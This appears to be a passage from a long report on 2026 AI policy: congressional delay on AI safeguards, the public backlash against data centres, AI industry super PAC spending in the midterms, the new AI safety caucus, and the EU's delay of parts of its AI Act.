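The pre-election recess explains only part of the delay. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came about two months before the midterms, when the House was about to leave Washington until early November. On 11 September a group of Democrats led by Sam Liccardo of California asked Johnson to keep the House in session until it had passed safeguards, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026). Johnson refused. Schatz thought the Senate should return early only if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the weeks afterwards. Congress had still passed no law by early December.

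Congress has acted quickly in other crises, even under divided government. AP's report cites the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. In both cases, millions of people were already losing money or falling ill, and the president wanted a bill. The AI incidents of 2026 damaged companies' systems, while the worst harms that Coxon and Amodei described were predictions. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told AP. Apparently the incidents were serious enough to change what executives said but did not give most legislators a constituency that had been hurt.

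Trump's opposition probably mattered more. Johnson largely deferred to him, and a Republican who voted for strict rules would have angered the president weeks before an election, for a bill he might veto. The accord gave Republican leaders something to point to instead of a bill, and Johnson praised it as a statement of principles by the industry. But it can't have been their original reason for refusing, because Johnson had ruled out quick legislation on 13 September, more than two weeks before the companies signed.

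The parties also disagreed about what a law should contain. Cruz wanted federal standards to limit state laws. Many Democrats had spent a year resisting such limits, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were still arguing over them. Hawley supported mandatory testing of models before release and planned a bill to make developers liable for harm, but he was reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory. On 10 September, people involved in the Klobuchar talks said the senators might introduce their bill within a week. On 29 September, Cruz was still working on it and warning against legislating hastily.

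Democrats had their own reason to wait. In June, before any of the incidents, Semafor reported that many of them preferred to leave AI legislation until after the election, when they might have more control over the result. When asked about passing something in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell replied, "It's June." The incidents led Warner and others to press for an immediate vote, but the election then gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. If they had accepted Cruz's terms in December, they would have given up state powers that the next Congress might have left in place.

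State legislators could act without waiting for Trump or the new Congress. In September, Newsom signed California's two bills on outside assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to designate organisations that will assess frontier models, and until 1 January 2029 to set up a register of auditors. The accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so neither law could help to check those auditors.

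## Data centres and public opinion

Data centres are large buildings full of computers, on which companies train and run AI models. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Voters are more likely to notice a data centre being built nearby than a bill on frontier AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

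### How the buildings became an issue

To serve a large data centre, a utility may have to build new power lines and substations. If it spends $500 million on them and spreads the cost over a million customers, each customer pays $500. Households can also end up paying for lines to a data centre that is never built. But a data centre can also lower bills by helping to pay for the existing grid. Whether bills rise or fall overall depends mostly on who pays for the new equipment.

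Residents also object to the noise, the loss of farmland and the water that some data centres use for cooling. In Kansas, voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

The issue was already affecting campaigns in 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity companies in Georgia. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, said voters' main concern was affordability, with data centres "a very close second". WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) also cites Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects from March to June 2025, compared with $64 billion from May 2024 to March 2025. Construction was booming, so part of the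 increase may be because there were more projects to oppose.

### Texas pauses its grid approvals

In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 the state was the country's second-largest data-centre market after Virginia. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had received requests from large users for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times its record demand. About 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres.

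On 3 August Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit these projects before any could go ahead. The audit would cover each company's public subsidies, power and water use, plans to limit noise, and owners, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Abbott cited grid reliability and Texans' quality of life, and complained that some data centres had not answered an earlier survey. He was also running for re-election, and *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) described a growing public backlash.

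The pause might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory, or to sites that generate all their own power, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She promised a moratorium until legislators protected households from higher electricity prices and gave local communities more power to restrict projects. She defeated Abbott in November.

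Abbott had ordered a second pause on 21 September, this time on environmental permits. The state's environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed its approvals, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. By early December, developers of 95 per cent of the projects had answered the audit. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, but by 3 December the developers of only six had said they were open to it (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)).

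The pause held up less than 474 gigawatts of actual construction. In September ERCOT excluded projects totalling 302 gigawatts from the first group it would study, and the chair of the utility regulator had already said that much of the requested demand would never come to Texas. Hinojosa's moratorium may also be limited. She has said it would apply to new permits, which would spare the roughly 25 gigawatts of projects already under construction, according to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*.

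The more lasting rules come from Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in June 2025, more than a year before the pause. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains that the law requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and, in some circumstances, to cut their consumption. In November 2026 the regulator's staff proposed a standard contract under the law that would make these users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid.

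### The Sanders moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres that use more than 20 megawatts. More than 230 organisations had asked Congress for a moratorium in December 2025.

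According to WIRED's *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026), the proposed moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws to keep data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Those laws would also have to stop technology companies from releasing products that threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the bill as a pause in the development of AI itself. The bill therefore goes much further than most local campaigns, and would use limits on data centre construction to control AI.

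The bill would change who benefits from gridlock in Congress. Companies can now build data centres while Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium they could not build until it acted, so their allies would have a strong reason to negotiate. However, a freeze could last for years, because lifting it would require Congress to agree on climate, labour, privacy and AI safety, and it has struggled to pass a law on any one of these.

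Opponents say a freeze would help China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag". The Data Center Coalition, whose members would lose business, warned of lost jobs, lost local taxes and slower internet services. The China argument is stronger against this bill than against most local limits, because a company that one town turns away can build in another. Most legislators in both parties rejected the moratorium. The bill went to Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

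### Piqua votes out its commissioners

NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted in November 2026 to restrict data centres. One was Piqua, in south-west Ohio. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they count different measures.

In November 2025 Piqua's commissioners approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta on 600 acres of city land. They used an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). The city called the project a "monumental win" and expected more than 1,000 construction jobs, 100 permanent jobs paying an average of $100,000 a year, and new tax revenue. Meta later pledged $8 million for the police and fire departments (WHIO-TV's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua*). The investment is about $10 million per permanent job, which helps explain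 why residents saw little benefit for themselves.

A local group, Save Piqua, collected signatures for a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts and for a vote to recall three of the five commissioners, including the mayor. One of its members said that as many Democrats as Republicans signed. The ban passed with 67 per cent of the vote, and more than 70 per cent voted to remove the commissioners, according to WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). One voter told WVXU that the approval felt "done sneakily", so part of the anger was about how the commissioners had decided.

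Meta's project may survive the vote. Work on it had begun, and the city said it did not know whether the ban applied. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. A city that changes its rules late also risks a lawsuit. A developer sued nearby Urbana in June after the city adopted a moratorium and new zoning rules. The developer has offered Urbana $50 million to settle the case and let the project go ahead. If Urbana refuses, it could owe more than $100 million in damages. Its voters still approved a ban on data centres above 7.5 megawatts.

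After Piqua's recall, leaders of the nearby city of Union unanimously approved a data centre, and residents began collecting signatures to recall them too (WHIO-TV's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center*).

### What the polls measured

In August 2026 researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults about building data centres in their own communities. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 per cent were opposed, including 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans. A Heatmap survey published the same month found that 75 per cent were opposed.

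These polls measure opinion on one kind of building in one place. Someone can oppose a data centre nearby but be happy to have it in the next county, or dislike the building but have no view on how OpenAI tests its models. In the August survey, 28 per cent of people explaining their opposition in their own words mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

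Opinion of AI itself is also poor. In the NBC News exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that, in the network's own exit poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while people who expected it to help were more open to one. Fear of AI may make people oppose data centres, or a fight over a data centre may make them think worse of AI.

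Pollsters need a separate question to measure how much an issue matters to voters. The polling group Navigator found that the share of voters naming AI as a priority rose from 7 to 21 per cent. The increase shows growing attention to AI, but it doesn't show which policies those voters want. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy (The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

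The figure was much higher in the NBC exit poll, where 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor (23 per cent) or a major factor (33 per cent) in their vote for Congress. The figure is higher partly because voters rated the issue on its own. A voter can call prices, immigration and AI all major factors, but in a ranking has to put one above the others.

The question also joined two subjects, so the responses cannot be separated by subject afterwards. The result would be 56 per cent if 45 per cent of voters cared only about electricity bills and 11 per cent only about AI, or if those two figures were reversed. Nazzaro and Frazin reported the figures as being about data centres alone, while other outlets described them as covering AI and data centres. A pollster would have to ask about each subject separately to find out which mattered.

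Even a well-worded exit poll would not show that AI changed anyone's vote. Voters give their reasons after they have chosen, and a loyal Democrat can sincerely call data centres a major factor without having considered voting Republican. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The August survey provides somewhat better evidence of an effect. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But people who had already turned against Trump for other reasons might also have come to oppose an industry he supported.

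*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Shaunna Thomas, who runs a super PAC that campaigns against the industry, credited the "revolt against data centers" for the election results. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, called such claims "wish-casting" and said that the election was a referendum on Trump and the economy. Until someone tests these claims better, both sides are mostly asserting what suits them. Researchers could interview the same voters before and after a local fight over a data centre, or compare places with a proposed data centre to similar places without one.

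### Whether party leaders can divide voters

On many issues, voters take their position from politicians they trust. Trump strongly supported data centres before the election, yet a small majority of Republicans in the August survey opposed having one nearby, which suggests his support had limited influence. It may explain some or all of the 24-point gap between the parties, but Republicans may already have been less hostile than Democrats.

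A survey experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents that Trump supports a proposed data centre, tell the other half nothing about his position, and compare Republicans' answers in the two groups. A similar test on frontier safety rules might well give a different result, because people know less about the subject and it doesn't involve a building they can see.

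Republican politicians also took inconsistent positions. Abbott and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, turned against unrestricted construction as the backlash grew. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, said after the election that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Opinion may divide more sharply if Democrats in Congress make AI regulation their own cause and Republican leaders unite against it.

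### What the anger has produced

So far, opposition to data centres has mostly produced rules on electricity and land. The November measures capped the size or power demand of data centres, paused construction, or required voters' approval. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87 per cent of voters backed a rule requiring data centres with tax breaks to put up a bond guaranteeing the local revenue they promise (Evans, 2026, *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*). At state level, Oregon paused certain permits, California passed legislation on data centres' energy use, and New York's governor ordered the one-year pause on new projects.

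Congress has also focused on power costs. Senate Democrats blocked the House's September bill because they thought it did too little to protect households, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to open debate on a broader energy bill, which includes a provision to make AI companies pay for the power and grid upgrades they need (Greenwood's *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (2026)).

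A company could obey all these rules and still release a dangerous model. The rules address what most opponents complained about, and they use powers that towns and utility regulators already have. They are also relatively easy for companies to accept, since a company like Meta can pay for a substation more easily than it can prove that a model is safe. The frontier AI laws in California and New York came from separate campaigns, although public anger may have helped Illinois pass its own.

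Local limits could still slow frontier AI by making computing power scarcer, but the evidence so far is weak. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Data Center Watch's much larger totals include projects that opponents stopped by other means, such as lawsuits or pressure on developers. Scarcity would also benefit companies that already own data centres. The National Law Review expects them to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents.

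The new Congress may respond to some of this anger with rules on AI models, since many Democrats campaigned against both data centres and the companies behind them. The next proposals in the states still concern data centres rather than models. Hinojosa wants the Texas legislature to act on electricity prices and local control in its 2027 session, and campaigners in Ohio hope to add a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to the state constitution in the same year.

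## AI super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs campaigned on opposite sides of AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless adequate federal laws replace them. People and companies in the AI industry supplied much of the money for both.

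### The model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funds to elect friendly legislators. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake builds a very large fund, attacks a few candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supports friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties.

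Super PAC attacks work mainly by influencing legislators who aren't attacked. Suppose a super PAC has $100 million. It can't outspend opponents in all 435 House districts, but it can spend $10 million against each of three vulnerable legislators and keep the other $70 million. Other legislators then know that they could be attacked too. If some of them stay quiet about AI policy as a result, the super PAC has influenced them without spending anything on their races.

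A super PAC's threat to politicians depends on its reputation for winning. When the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, the crypto super PAC Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, thinks much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from fear of this kind of defeat (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

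A super PAC can attack an opponent on crime or immigration if voters care more about those subjects than about its donors' cause. Other politicians will still know why it chose that opponent, though many voters won't. Leading the Future did name its cause in an early advertisement against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. It argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

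### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 under Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who had been a spokesman for Fairshake. One affiliate, Think Big, spends on Democratic candidates, and another, American Mission, on Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, 2026).

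The network says it opposes policies that stifle innovation or let China take the lead in AI. Its biggest donors, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, have money in AI companies. Smaller donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

A few months later, former House members Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First. Carson, a Democrat, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Stewart is a Republican. Public First has one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values), and a nonprofit (Public First Action). The nonprofit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026).

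Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections, Sledge reports, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. The condition may not restrict the network much, because if Anthropic's money pays for research and lobbying, other donors' money can go to campaigns. Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, but it also competes with OpenAI for customers and investors.

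Guardrails Alliance joined the campaign in June 2026 in support of stricter rules. Meta funds super PACs that try to influence AI policy in Texas and California. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen set up his own super PAC, You Can Push Back, to support Bores.

### What the spending totals count

Super PACs must report their spending on federal candidates to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Journalists and researchers add up these reports, while the super PAC networks publish their own totals, which can include state races and the work of their nonprofits. Stan (2026) bases the total in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* on White's tracker of FEC reports.

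| Amount | Whose spending | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | All AI super PACs | Races for Congress up to mid-June 2026 | Michigan Public |
| $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries for Congress | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats, whole election cycle | Stan |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | The midterms, apparently including state races | NDTV Profit |
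| More than $63 million | Public First | The midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The last two figures add up to $117 million, compared with $79 million in White's tracker. State races account for some of the gap. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, which a count of House and Senate seats leaves out. Spending by the nonprofits may account for some of the rest.

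Fundraising totals also depend on which groups are counted. Leading the Future says its whole network raised $125 million in 2025, but the main super PAC reported only $50.3 million in its FEC filing. By any of these counts, the AI networks' totals were smaller than what some individual donors spent; Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election.

### New York's 12th district

In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from a Manhattan seat that Democrats win easily. Leading the Future made him its first target.

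FEC records show that its network spent about $8.2 million against Bores. NDTV Profit and Stan both report that Public First spent about $15 million for him, but HR NEWS gives $13.2 million, based on FEC records. The lower figure is consistent with Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks. The higher figure may include the nearly $2 million that Larsen's super PAC spent on Bores, which is about the difference between the two figures.

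On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, by 39.1 per cent to 35 per cent with 85 per cent of the vote counted. Leading the Future could claim a victory, and the margin was small enough that $8 million of attacks could have decided the race.

But Lasher had other advantages. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him. Including Leading the Future's attacks on Bores, spending on Lasher's side came to about $18 million, while Public First and Larsen spent $15 million to $17 million for Bores. The totals were close, so spending alone does not explain the result.

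Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores, who might have lost by more without them. Michigan Public reported before the vote that the advertisements and mailers seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. Bores has said much the same, though as the losing candidate he has a motive to say so.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules could choose either man. That makes it hard to tell from the result whether voters favored regulation. Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote a state AI law, out of Congress, but Lasher may vote much as Bores would have.

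White argued before the primary that one junior House member would make little difference to AI law, and that the winning side would use its victory to threaten other candidates. It is hard to tell whether the threat worked, because legislators who decide not to sponsor a bill leave no record of that decision. The FRONTIER Act gained sponsors after the primary, so Leading the Future at least did not deter every legislator.

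The effect on Leading the Future's own donors was clearer. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates his withdrawal to September. In mid-October Conway, the only Democrat among the super PAC's named donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

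Both men withdrew after their side had won its most prominent race. The attack had drawn unwanted attention to the donors. Crypto's donors drew less of it in 2024, when crypto mattered little to voters, whereas a candidate could gain support by running against the AI industry.

Both networks then spent little on contested general-election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had $34 million in the bank and had spent $7.4 million on the general election, only 31 per cent of it in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million. Sledge calculates that these races received only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending.

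Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Leading the Future instead said that primaries were a better place to make candidates known and influence their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group put $27.4 million into primaries. Its reason is plausible, since the primary decides who wins in many districts, but it doesn't explain why two of the group's donors backed out.

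### The results in November

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 (85 per cent) won. Two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59 per cent). The gap mostly reflects which races each network entered rather than how effective each network was.

Leading the Future supported many candidates who were likely to win anyway. Before the summer primaries, it announced spending on Republicans endorsed by Trump, including Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Both were already favourites for their party's Senate nomination, according to Fox News (2026). Supporting a likely winner can earn a fund goodwill without changing who sits in Congress.

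Suppose that neither network changed any result, and that each supported 14 candidates with an even chance of winning while all its other candidates were certain to win. Leading the Future could then expect 41 wins from its 48 candidates, 34 of them certain and seven from the even races. Public First could expect 10 wins from its 17 candidates, three of them certain and seven from the even races.

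These match the two networks' actual records, even though the example assumes that neither network had any influence and that both did equally well in close races. The real mix of seats was surely less tidy, but a fund can raise its win rate as much as it likes by backing more candidates in safe seats.

Most of Fairshake's wins came in races its candidates were favoured to win. Its spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to support candidates who lost. Sherrod Brown won his bid to return to the Senate despite the $64 million the industry spent to stop him.

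The super PACs' record in the primaries also looks worse when measured by dollars instead of races. White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI super PACs together achieved their goal in 80 of 88 primaries, but spent 28 per cent of their money on the losing side, because they spent the most on a few difficult contests. Pro-Israel groups had a similar record. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that 169 of the 185 candidates they backed won, but that the lobbying group AIPAC and its affiliates lost the Michigan Senate race, reportedly their most expensive ever.

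The national swing to the Democrats complicates the comparison further. Most Republicans in close races lost, whichever AI network supported them. American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each of two losing Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million each against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Both lost, so it could claim a perfect record, but Flint was running in a very bad year for Republicans.

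The industry's most expensive loss in the general election was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, together spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Reports that put the spending at about $2 million count only American Mission. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

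The advertisements did not necessarily hurt Graham. Miller and colleagues report that the money arrived in the final weeks, as her seat looked increasingly at risk. A fund that backs struggling candidates will tend to have a worse record than one that backs favourites, even if its advertisements win votes and the other fund's don't.

A better test would compare candidates who received AI money with candidates of the same party who did not, in races that forecasters had rated equally close. That would separate the effect of the money from the swing to the Democrats, which many observers attributed to the Iran war and fuel prices. It would still not measure any influence the money had on what candidates promised during the campaign.

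### Winners who disagree with their backers

A candidate who accepts a super PAC's help has no legal obligation to it. The clearest example is Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose.

Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, said after winning that AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". He wants federal guardrails, which is compatible with Leading the Future's demand for a single set of national rules, so he may disagree with his backers only about how strict those rules should be. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 from Think Big, stayed closer to the group's position and stressed that federal law should preserve innovation and competitiveness.

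Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte in his California primary as a proven champion of the industry's agenda. Less than two months later, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set the limits on state laws that his backers wanted but also impose binding duties on frontier developers.

Leading the Future may need less from its candidates than Public First does, because 41 senators can block strict rules, while Public First needs majorities that agree on a text to pass a bill. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters much more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, the Fairshake model has become much less effective on AI, though members may fear the money more once voters turn to other issues.

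### The new Congress

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, gained six governorships for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general will decide how those states respond to federal attempts to override their AI laws.

Two incoming House members have worked on state AI laws. Scott Wiener did so in California, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's original law. Public First supported both candidates and gave $3 million to a committee that backed Wiener. William Lawrence, an incoming Democrat from Michigan, built his campaign around opposing a local data centre and has called for a pause in AI development (Crowell & Moring).

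New members will have less influence over AI bills than the committee chairs. Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, is due to chair the House Science Committee. AI is one of her priorities, but she expects politics to make legislating on it harder than on quantum computing or fusion, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. She was already the committee's senior Democrat in 2024, when its Democrats objected to Wiener's SB 1047. In the Senate, Sheldon Whitehouse is expected to chair the Judiciary Committee and Cantwell the Commerce Committee, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). No House chair becomes official before the new Congress meets.

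Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select committee on AI, which could hold hearings on matters that several committees now share and perhaps write bills on them. Jeffries has left open the possibility of creating the committee, and said in September that lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)).

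The Senate has a similar disagreement. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted a joint House-Senate committee on AI, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports such a committee. Several Democrats are planning investigations through the existing committees. Jim Himes, for instance, has promised that the House Intelligence Committee will pursue the Nvidia affair next year, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

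House members from both parties have also set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran announced it on 19 November, citing the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents involving Anthropic. The caucus plans to draft and endorse bills, and to have developers and experts brief members soon after an incident, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). It cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

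Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 other founding members are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the seven come from Utah, including Celeste Maloy, whom Public First supported. The seven also include Obernolte, whom Leading the Future supported.

The members agree that AI poses serious risks but want very different laws:

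- Yassamin Ansari and Greg Casar support a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly break some of its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026)).
- Josh Gottheimer wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
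- Moran and Ted Lieu want developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown after an incident (Broadband Breakfast).

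## How the European Union delayed parts of its AI Act and Britain did not legislate

The European Union passed a general law on AI in 2024, and in 2026 it postponed the part most European companies would have noticed. Britain's government promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 but had not introduced one by early December 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2021 to regulate AI according to the risk of each use. The member states and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of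 the threshold in the American state laws), the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Separate rules cover high-risk uses. A company that sells AI for hiring, credit scoring or policing, or builds it into products such as medical devices and lifts, must manage the risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system.

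### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties on general-purpose models only broadly, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice with the details. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups took part in the consultations. The experts issued three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that does not sign it still has to obey the Act.

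Companies complained that drafts of the code went beyond the Act, especially on outside testing and copyright. The US government's mission in Brussels reportedly lobbied against the code too. Civil society groups wanted developers to assess more kinds of harm, including discrimination, but in the March draft the experts made assessing large-scale discrimination optional. Assessment stayed mandatory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The final text had 10 safety commitments, down from 16 in March. It kept outside evaluation of the most advanced models, but with exceptions, for example when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

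The companies therefore got a shorter code, and safety advocates kept most of what they cared about. The groups concerned with everyday harms lost the most, much as they did in the US House draft of June 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. At the time, Meta let anyone download its most capable models, which makes it hard to monitor how people use them, so it had more to fear from the safety chapter than its rivals did. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the other two, on transparency and copyright.

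### The Digital Omnibus

A week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called for a pause, and France and Germany later backed a delay of the high-risk rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the Act and that Washington had also raised concerns.

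The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk duties began, and denied that the EU was backing down. More than 120 digital-rights groups, consumer organisations and unions opposed the package, which they saw as a retreat from protections that legislators had only just agreed.

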